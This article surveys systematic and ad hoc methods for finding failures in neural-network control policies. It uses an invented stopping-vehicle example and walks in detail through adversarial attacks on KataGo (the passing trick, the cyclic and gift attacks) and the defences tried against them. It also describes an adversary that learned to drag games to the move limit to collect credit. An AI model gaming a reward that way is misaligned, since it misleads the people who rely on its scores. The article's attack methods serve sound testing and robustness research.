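# Systematic and ad hoc methods for finding failures in neural-network decision policies

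## Policies, failures and what makes a search systematic

A neural-network decision policy is a trained function that maps a system's current observation to its next action. It might choose a move from a Go board, a turn from an aircraft's sensor readings, or a steering angle from a car's camera image. Engineers train such functions because writing the rules by hand is too hard, but nobody can tell where the trained network will fail by reading it. A policy can perform very well on average and still fail badly in a few rare situations. Software testers, control engineers, logicians and machine-learning researchers have all worked on finding those situations before the policy goes into use, mostly using their own terms.

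Some searches for failures are ad hoc. A person tests a hunch about a weakness, or trains an attacker against one particular system and tunes the attacker until the system fails. Systematic methods specify in advance which situations to search, what counts as a failure and when to stop. Both approaches can find failures. They differ most when they find none, because an ad hoc search that finds no failure is hardly any evidence that the policy is safe.

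### The policy and its loop

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy maps states to actions, though it often sees only an observation, which is a partial or noisy view of the state. A trajectory, or run, is the resulting sequence of alternating states and actions. The policy and its environment form a closed loop when they run together so that each action changes what the policy sees next.

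A small invented case shows the loop at work. Call it the stopping example. A vehicle stands $x$ metres from a wall, with $x$ somewhere between 0 and 10 at the start. Each second it measures the gap and advances by

$$u(x) = 0.5x + 400R(x-4) - 800R(x-4.01) + 400R(x-4.02),$$

where $R(z) = \max(0,z)$. The new gap is $x - u(x)$, and a negative gap is a collision. The function $R$ is the standard building block of neural networks, and since $0.5x$ equals $0.5R(x)$ for any gap that is not negative, this policy is a real, if tiny, network with one hidden layer of four units.

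For almost every gap, the last three terms vanish or cancel, and the vehicle covers half the remaining distance, so a gap of 6 metres shrinks to 3, then to 1.5. Between 4 and 4.02 metres, these terms add a narrow spike to the distance the vehicle advances. At $x = 4.01$ it advances 6.005 metres and crashes. The vehicle crashes from starts in about (4.005, 4.015) and (8.010, 8.030), and all other starts are safe. These two intervals contain 0.30% of starts drawn uniformly from [0, 10].

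### What counts as a failure

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In the stopping example, the specification is that the gap never falls below zero. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives one from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Both are safety properties, meaning that some bad event never happens, so a single run in which the event happens refutes them. A requirement that something good eventually happens is harder to refute, because if it hasn't happened yet in a run, it might still happen later.

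A policy can meet its specification without doing what people want. Pezze and Young make this point about software in general, and it applies to decision policies too. For example, a vehicle that never moves satisfies the stopping specification.

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a failure. In a simulator it may be a few lines of code. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test policies on standard control tasks, including Cart Pole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a hinged pole. Their oracle counts a run as a failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and as a pass if neither happens in 500 steps. They also consider a test valid only if some sequence of actions could have passed it, since otherwise a "failure" may just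 mean that the task was impossible. In the stopping example, the vehicle could always have stayed where it was, so every crash can be attributed to the policy.

A disturbance is anything the tester may vary, such as the starting state, sensor noise or the behaviour of other agents. Lin and colleagues vary only the initial configuration. Corso and colleagues allow a new disturbance at every step, so a test is a sequence of disturbances, and the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run. The stopping example has one disturbance, the starting gap.

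Failing runs tend to come in groups. Marzari and colleagues observe that failures of learned policies often arise from structured regions of states. Lin and colleagues plotted failing starts for nine policies on three control tasks and saw both solid blocks and scattered points. A failure mode is a group of failing runs that share a cause, so one mode can appear as several blocks on a plot. The stopping example has two blocks of failing starts but one failure mode, because the vehicle crashes from starts near 4.01 and near 8.02 because of the same spike. Removing the spike would fix both, but patching the policy's behaviour only around 8.02 would leave the vehicle crashing from starts near 4.01.

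### Why a good average is weak evidence

The stopping policy differs from the harmless rule "advance half the gap" by an average of 4 millimetres over all gaps from 0 to 10 metres. A tester who tried 100 random starts would have about a three in four chance of seeing no crash.

Trained policies can also fail too rarely for their average score to show it clearly. The Cart Pole policy that Lin and colleagues tested failed from 226 of 100,000 random starts. A run that survives all 500 steps scores 500, so even if every failing run had scored zero, the average would have been 498.87. The score also doesn't help locate failures, because every passing run earns the same reward, whether the pole nearly fell or hardly moved.

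Testing can miss rarer failures entirely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and found that it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a tester drawing random starts would have needed more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. In a second experiment, they compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester had no grounds for choosing among those 36. A search that concentrated on difficult starts exposed the weak versions quickly, and the policy it selected was more than three times as robust.

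How much failures matter depends on the harm they do. If a fallen pole does no harm, it is reasonable to judge a policy by its average score. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, and repeat this for each new version of the policy if it ignored earlier results.

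### How errors compound

Unlike an image classifier's label, a policy's action changes the state that becomes its next input, so a policy can lead itself into situations its training never covered. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy may be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run. At 8.02 metres, the stopping policy advances 4.01 metres. That decision is sensible in itself, so a test of single decisions would pass this start, but the move leaves the worst gap for the next decision.

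Errors can also accumulate without any single step being obviously bad. A deviation that grows by 10% a step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The problem is as old as learning from demonstrations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it back to Pomerleau's 1988 work. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that its severity depends on the kind of action. The paper considers a policy fitted to recordings of an expert and compares its error on the recorded states with its error when it runs by itself for $H$ steps. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, earlier theory shows that the second error exceeds the first by at most a polynomial factor in $H$, and sometimes by a factor independent of $H$. With continuous actions, such as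 steering angles, the paper constructs problems in which the second error is larger by a factor of at least $e^{cH}$, for some constant $c > 0$, for any smooth, deterministic imitator, even though the system damps out disturbances when left to itself.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system is the real one. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Anything the learner does to imitate well destabilises one of the systems, where small errors then grow exponentially. In the accompanying simulation, feeding the system zeros gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

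This theorem describes the worst case. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it, and so can ordinary imitation if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. The theorem does not establish how often real controllers drift off course, but it does show that a small error on the test data does not guarantee a small error in use.

Feedback that shrinks errors can also cause failures. Halving the gap also halves the difference between any two gaps, which is normally useful. In the stopping example, however, it maps a 2-centimetre band of starts around 8.02 into the 1-centimetre band around 4.01 where the vehicle crashes.

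### Four tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the search for failures into three tasks. They leave a fourth, proving that no failure exists, to formal verification. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats sampling and formal methods within one framework, and it helps to see all four tasks together. Here $\mathbf{x}$ denotes the disturbances in a run, $f(\mathbf{x})$ the run they produce, $\psi$ the set of runs that satisfy the specification, and $p(\mathbf{x})$ how likely the disturbances are.

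| Task | In symbols | Answer for the stopping example, uniform starts |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure (falsification) | find $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ | 4.01, for instance |
| Find the likeliest failure | maximise $p(\mathbf{x})$ subject to $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ | all failing starts tie |
| Estimate the failure probability | $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}]$ | about 0.0030 |
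| Prove that there is no failure | $f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi$ for every allowed $\mathbf{x}$ | false on [0, 10], true on [0, 4] |

In the third row, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of runs that fail.

One counterexample, meaning a concrete input or run that violates the specification, completes the first task and shows that the answer to the fourth is no. Neither task requires knowing how likely anything is. The other two do, so somebody has to supply $p$ from data or expert judgement, and even a flawless search gives the wrong answer if $p$ is wrong. If the starts followed a bell curve centred on 7 metres, for example, the most likely failure would be a start just above 8.010, and the failure probability would also change, even though the policy had not.

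Estimating a failure probability also requires a more thorough search than falsification does. Uesato and colleagues note that a failure search can stop at one failure, whereas an efficient estimate has to draw on all of them. A tester who stops after finding the crash from 4.01 metres misses the interval around 8.02 metres, which holds two thirds of the crashing starts. Even a failure probability of zero does not prove that a policy never fails, because a policy that crashed only from exactly 4.01 metres would have a failure probability of zero under uniform starts.

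### What makes a search systematic

A systematic search has a stated space (which disturbances it may try, and over what ranges), specification, procedure (how it picks the next test) and budget (when it stops), and it produces a result that other people can check. An ad hoc attack lacks at least a stated space and a stopping rule.

Suppose a tester runs the stopping policy from every tenth of a metre between 0 and 10. The space, the specification and the budget of 101 runs are all explicit, and anyone can check the results with a spreadsheet. All 101 runs pass. A search can therefore meet every condition for being systematic and still miss every failure. The tester does have an exact account of what the search covered, namely 101 starting points and none of the positions between them. Someone who tried starting points ad hoc for an hour would have learned more about the policy if they had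 happened to find the failure at 4.01 metres, but if they had given up without finding it, they would have learned nothing that anyone else could use.

Lin and colleagues found a less obvious version of this in one of the tools they compared, which trains a generative model to propose tests. They ran it 20 times on Mountain Car, where the policy must rock a weak car up a hill within 200 steps. Each run was limited to 100,000 tests, and 19 runs found no failures. Yet the policy failed from 56 of 100,000 random starts, and random testing needed 2,177 tests on average to find a first failure. The generative tool had concentrated its tests in a few regions that didn't contain the failures.

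Methods can be more or less systematic, and most have an ad hoc part. In the method that Lin and colleagues propose, a person first names the value of each test quantity that looks hardest. An algorithm then spreads tests across the space by choosing each one far from the earlier ones. It also favors the named values, and a parameter sets how strongly. For Mountain Car, they named a standing start near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, but the failures clustered nearer −0.3. Their method still found a first failure after 444 tests on average, much sooner than random testing, though a rival tool guided by the reward needed only 96. The choice of −0.5 was a hunch, like any attacker's, but they recorded it as a setting, so another tester can see that it was off and change it.

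Attacks found by hand also meet some of the conditions. When a person tricks a strong Go program into a lost position, the rules of Go supply the oracle and anyone can inspect the game record. A proof is at the other extreme because it covers every case in its stated space. For searches in between, someone has to decide when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe two common criteria, stopping once the estimated failure probability is below some threshold with high confidence, or once the tests fill the space densely enough. A person still has to choose the threshold or the required density.

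### Three senses of repeatability

Checking someone else's result can mean rerunning the search, replaying a failure it found, or confirming the claim with a separate implementation. A result may pass one of these checks and fail another.

Rerunning a search that uses random numbers will usually produce different tests, but its typical performance should be repeatable. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each method 20 times with different random seeds and reported averages. Only one run of the generative tool on Mountain Car found a failure, at test 23,851, and publishing that run alone would have made the tool look slow but effective.

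A failure can be replayed only if the same disturbances produce the same run. Lin and colleagues ensured this by fixing the random seed whenever they executed a test, while still choosing the tests at random. Repeatability is harder to achieve in physical systems. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a path planner that generates random candidate routes and picks the best. A tester who carefully controls the random numbers may be able to reproduce the planner's behaviour in isolation, but inside a whole vehicle, small differences in the initial conditions can make this practically impossible.

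A recorded failure may also no longer occur once the policy changes. Uesato and colleagues replayed every start that had caused a fall during training. For one of their humanoid policies, none of those starts caused a fall any more, although the policy still failed from others. *DreamTest* (2026), which describes a method for searching with a learned model of the environment, notes that a search that begins from known failures can find them again and count them as discoveries. To avoid this, the method runs every candidate on the final policy and counts only new failures.

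An attack found by hand can often be replayed even though the search that found it is hard to rerun. If someone finds by chance that a vehicle crashes when started at 4.01, anyone can start it there and watch it crash, but nobody can repeat the search because it followed no procedure.

Confirming a claim with a new implementation is the most demanding of the three, and it catches mistakes that the other two repeat. For example, if the simulator has the physics wrong, a spurious crash will recur every time it is replayed. Incomplete papers also cause the most trouble for this method. Lin and colleagues found, when they set up one of the rival tools, that its paper did not report the settings and that the published code differed from the paper's formulas. They followed the code, and a team that rebuilt the tool from the paper alone would have tested a different one.

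## Attacks devised by people and attacks learned by training

People who try to break a particular policy usually alter what it observes, put it in an unusual situation, or train an opponent to beat it. The best-documented case is in the board game Go, where researchers beat a superhuman program, its developer trained it to resist, and researchers attacked it again, several times over. This makes it possible to check what happened after a defence seemed to have worked, which is rare.

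### Altering what the policy observes

Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and some of the first attacks on deep policies used the same idea. In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked policies by perturbing their observations. Most later attacks did the same, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023).

The attacker can also learn which changes to make. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on images, describes a method called PA-AD in which the attacker is itself a policy. At each step $t$ it sees the observation and adds a perturbation $\delta_t$. Training adjusts the attacker's weights $\phi$ so that the victim, meaning the policy under attack, collects as little reward $r_t$ as possible:

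$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The constraint means that no single component of the observation, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

Somebody has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the result depends heavily on the choice. Suppose an attacker may add 10 centimetres to every distance reading in the stopping example. Each move then changes the gap from $x$ to $(x - 0.1)/2$, so the gap eventually falls below zero. A vehicle that starts 6 metres away crashes on its sixth move, and a vehicle that starts at any other distance eventually crashes too. The spike does not cause these crashes, because the otherwise harmless rule "advance half the gap" would crash in the same way. The attack exposes a real weakness, since the vehicle leaves no margin for sensor error, but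 a tester who stopped there would not learn about the spike.

Some perturbations also give the attacker powers that no real opponent has. Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding two chosen moves to a Go board could make KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, play badly when it searched only briefly. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history implies KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a given move could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

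### Building odd situations by hand

A person who suspects a weakness can build a situation to test for it. The Go attacks began this way, when Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, constructed a board position that was troublesome for KataGo.

There is no procedure for coming up with a hunch about how to make a model fail, but writing the hunch down as a rule makes it easier to test and lets anyone rerun it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses such rules to attack a model that continues board games move by move, where a failure is an illegal reply. One rule picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another picks the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, to lead it away from familiar games. A third uses a probe, a small model that predicts the board position from the larger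 model's internal activity, and picks the move after which the probe's prediction is most wrong. The paper also includes an opponent that moves at random, as a baseline for judging the rules.

### Training an opponent

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2020. They trained opponents against policies for simulated robots, including humanoids that had learned by playing against themselves. The opponent could act only in the shared environment, and it often won by causing small changes in the victim's actions. However, the victims played below human level, so they may have lost only because they weren't very good.

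These attacks need different amounts of access. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the attacker sees what the victim observes but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or weights. Wang and colleagues assume "gray-box" access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but can't read its weights. Anyone who downloads a Go program has at least this level of access.

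The opponent is usually rewarded with the negative of the victim's reward, which can fail when the players are supposed to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a coin-collecting game in which such an opponent reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins itself, which reveals nothing about the victims. A corrected training method that rules out such sabotage did find a real weakness in a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself and only 4.6 with the adversary. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier attack on teams, in which the victims may have failed simply because they had lost a teammate.

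This problem does not arise in Go because one player's win is the other's loss. Testers also use the same kind of training to choose disturbances in a simulator, which is a form of falsification.

### How Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses both in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search is called a visit, so more visits per move mean more search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

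KataGo learned by self-play, and Wang and colleagues made three changes to that procedure to train an adversary. In one, which they call victim-play, the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The attack also uses a modified tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searching program does, so it rejects any plan that works only if the opponent blunders. Adversarial tree search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. The faster version samples a move directly from the network's probabilities, as if the victim did no search. A more accurate version reruns the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The faster version worked well enough for the main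 results.

Finally, the adversary trains against a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. It starts with random weights and would lose nearly every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first plays an old checkpoint, a copy of the network saved early in KataGo's training. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later checkpoints, and then to the final network with more and more search.

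The first adversary exploited how Go games are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo trained under don't remove doomed stones before counting the score. The adversary secured one small corner and scattered doomed stones across KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed before clearing them away, so its territory didn't count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

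This attack arguably exploited a quirk of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it exposed a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. But for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

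This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo.

A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo most of the time, so a high win rate alone wouldn't prove that the adversary had found a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether human amateurs, who would lose badly to KataGo, could beat the adversary, and found that they could do so easily.

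Human experts could also learn the attack. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs. The trained adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

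### Three defences

KataGo's developer began including hand-written cyclic positions in its training in December 2022, initially as the starting points of 0.08% of its self-play games. This soon stopped the known adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the hardened network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' win rates by the number of visits per move the attacked program was allowed. A dash marks combinations not discussed here.

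| Program attacked | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
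| Vision-transformer program | cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

The gift attack was new and relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo gives the adversary two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids that recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing this research, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. His best guess is that the network never learned the exception because the shape is harmless in ordinary games and the rule almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it fairly easily.

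The developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

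The second defence was an automated contest of nine rounds. Each round consisted of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the hardened KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all nine adversaries it had trained against (the original cyclic one and those from the first eight rounds), but the ninth round's adversary, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

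The researchers also trained a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and its training took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the 28,296 that had gone into the defended program. However, 21,681 of those 28,296 GPU-days were KataGo's ordinary training from before anyone tried to defend it. The defence itself added about 6,600 GPU-days, counting the adversaries used for practice, so the attack took about 21% as much compute as the defence.

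For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, so the network might have evaluated groups of stones locally and failed to track a ring that spans the board. They estimated that the new program reached top human level at 32,768 visits, but a cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games when the program used twice that many. Convolution alone therefore cannot explain the weakness, and they suspect self-play training. KataGo's developer offers a compatible explanation: rings are rare in self-play games, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them.

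Transformers may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. They tested it against the original cyclic adversary in 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. This is a clear improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's defence had reduced the same attack's success almost to zero, and new attacks still beat it.

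The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These improvements concern average play, which was already superhuman when the cyclic attack worked, so they do not show that the new networks resist the attack.

### How much of this is systematic

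These attacks are unusually easy for others to replay and confirm. Wang and colleagues released their code and put the adversary online for a month so that anyone could play it. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has game records and the settings of both players. KataGo's developer independently confirmed both attacks.

The training algorithm is public, but which attacks a rerun finds depends on many choices made along the way. Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack only because they chose to patch the passing trick and train again. Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary from an early checkpoint to encourage exploration. When they instead started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

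The researchers also had to intervene during training. Raising the victim's search from 4 visits directly to 8 nearly halted the gift adversary's progress, so they added smaller steps. Later the adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit, where it might get credit for a position it would have lost if play had continued. Counting such games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and the researchers then increased the penalty until they disappeared. In the nine-round experiment, they had no consistent rule for when to stop training each adversary. They documented all this carefully enough for another team to follow the same steps, but a team starting from scratch would probably make different choices.

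If the nine rounds count separately, the paper describes 15 newly trained adversaries, and 14 of them use cyclic attacks. This is not strong evidence that rings are KataGo's main weakness, because 13 of those 14 started from a network that already played a cyclic attack. The other two adversaries started from the same early checkpoint, which did not play a cyclic attack. The gift adversary found the gift attack, and the fresh one found a cyclic attack. Two runs are too few to establish which weaknesses are common.

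Training also doesn't reward an adversary for finding a second weakness once the first one wins. KataGo's developer points out that there are an enormous number of kinds of cyclic position, which differ in such things as the size of the ring and whether the group inside could survive. He expects any one adversary to settle on one or two of them more or less arbitrarily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an opponent.

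### Why people still attack case by case

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. No one had written a specification requiring it to judge rings of stones correctly, because no one knew that this was a problem. The adversary needed only the rules of Go to determine who had won. Once the attack was known, the developer could write down cyclic positions to train on, and a tester could write them down to build a test set. Finding failures that nobody has thought of requires searching without a precise description of the target.

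Unlike a fixed set of tests, attackers can also adapt to a defence. Testing the May 2024 network only against the two attacks it had trained on would have revealed almost no failures, but an adversary beat it after only 293 more GPU-days of training. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) automates this kind of contest for robot software, using coding agents that rewrite the attacks and defences in turn. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had begun to target the newest defence itself. However, each setting was run only once, so another run might have gone differently.

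A program may still be vulnerable when a trained attack fails to beat it. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against strong search. Someone who had stopped the training before then would have had good reason to call KataGo robust. The nine-round experiment is an even clearer case. The ninth-round adversary won 59% of games against the program at 4,096 visits, while a fresh adversary's training levelled off at a 4% win rate against the same program at the same setting, and a second fresh adversary reached 5%. Someone who had only the two fresh adversaries' results might have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program safe.

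### Exploitability

Game theory offers a way to turn attacks into a measurement. Let $u(\mu, \pi)$ be the average payoff that an opponent $\mu$ gets against the policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be its average payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\mu} u(\mu, \pi) - v.$$

The opponent that achieves the maximum is called a best response. Exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain from the policy's mistakes, so a perfect policy has an exploitability of zero.

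In Go, if a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and colours are assigned at random, then $v$ is one half and exploitability can be at most one half. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, apart from sampling error. Any trained opponent gives only a lower bound, because exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents and training finds at most an approximate best response.

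Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. At about the same time as Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues developed a method for training approximate best responses. Against a replica of the Go program AlphaZero, their opponents won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 search visits, which gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0.40 and 0.15.

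A failed attack shows only that a policy's exploitability is at least zero, which was already known. At 4,096 visits, the two fresh adversaries won 4% and 5% of games against the nine-round program, both far below one half, so they give a lower bound of zero. The ninth-round adversary raises the bound to 0.09. An attack can also fail in the stopping example, if the attacker chooses the starting gap and scores 1 for a crash. A perfect policy would stay still and never crash, and the best response starts the vehicle at 4.01 metres, so the policy's exploitability is 1, the worst possible. An attacker that tries 100 random starts will most likely find no crash and report a lower bound of zero.

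Exploitability can also fail to reflect an obvious weakness. At 65,536 visits, the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games, which adds nothing to the bound because it is less than half. Yet it won those games with an attack that an amateur could defend against almost every time. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a separate test called human robustness. A policy fails if an ordinarily skilled human, taking over at the right moments and without hindsight, would consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs passes this test.

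They also propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. Here too, experiments can only reveal weakness, so they cannot establish that this minimum is reassuringly high. Each successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the compute that attack used, but nobody can try every way of training an opponent to rule out one that needs less.

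## Falsification: searching for a run that breaks the specification

Falsification requires more preparation than training an opponent against KataGo, which requires only a way to tell who won. The tester needs a simulator, a list of the disturbances that may be varied, and a specification precise enough for a program to check. A program can then search for failures, using how close each run came to failing as well as whether it failed.

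The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a starting gap or a sequence of gusts, and simulates the policy and its environment under it. It then scores the run, giving a negative score if the run violated the specification. It uses the scores so far to choose the next disturbance, and repeats the process until a run scores below zero or the budget runs out. The search does not need access to the policy's internals, so the same method works on a neural network, a lookup table or a compiled program.

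### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic is a language for writing specifications about quantities that change over time. Its smallest formulas compare a quantity with a threshold, such as $x \ge 0$ for the gap in the stopping example. "And", "or" and "not" combine formulas, and temporal operators specify when a formula must hold. The formula $\square_{[0,5]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds, and $\lozenge_{[0,5]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that it holds at at least one of those moments.

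The robustness value $\rho$ replaces true or false with a number. For a formula $h(s_t) \ge 0$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, the robustness value is simply $h(s_t)$. Larger formulas get their values from their parts:

$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

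$$\rho(\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The value of an "always" formula is the lowest value that the condition inside it takes during the run, and the value of an "eventually" formula is the highest. "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "not" flips the sign.

Suppose the stopping vehicle must never hit the wall and must also come within 1 metre of it in five seconds:

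$$\square_{[0,5]}\,(x \ge 0)\ \wedge\ \lozenge_{[0,5]}\,(1 - x \ge 0).$$

In the run from 6 metres, the gaps are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875. The value of the "always" part is the smallest gap, 0.1875. The value of the "eventually" part is the largest value of $1-x$, which rises from −5 to 0.8125. "And" takes the smaller of the two values, so the run scores 0.1875 and passes. A vehicle that stayed parked at 6 metres would score 6 on the first part and −5 on the second, so it would fail with a score of −5. The run from 4.01 metres scores −1.995 because the vehicle ends up almost 2 metres past the wall.

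Taking a minimum or maximum causes problems when the quantities have different units. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of its requirements for a car's automatic transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. The robustness value is the larger of the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's peak speed. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car is crawling or almost at 35, so the score does not guide the search toward higher speeds. Corso and colleagues note that testers can avoid this by rescaling the quantities, but only if they know their ranges.

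### Choosing the next trial

Random sampling ignores the scores. If a share $p$ of disturbances cause failures, the first failure takes $1/p$ trials on average, or about 330 in the stopping example. This is slow when failures are rare, but a misleading score cannot affect the search, so random sampling is a good baseline.

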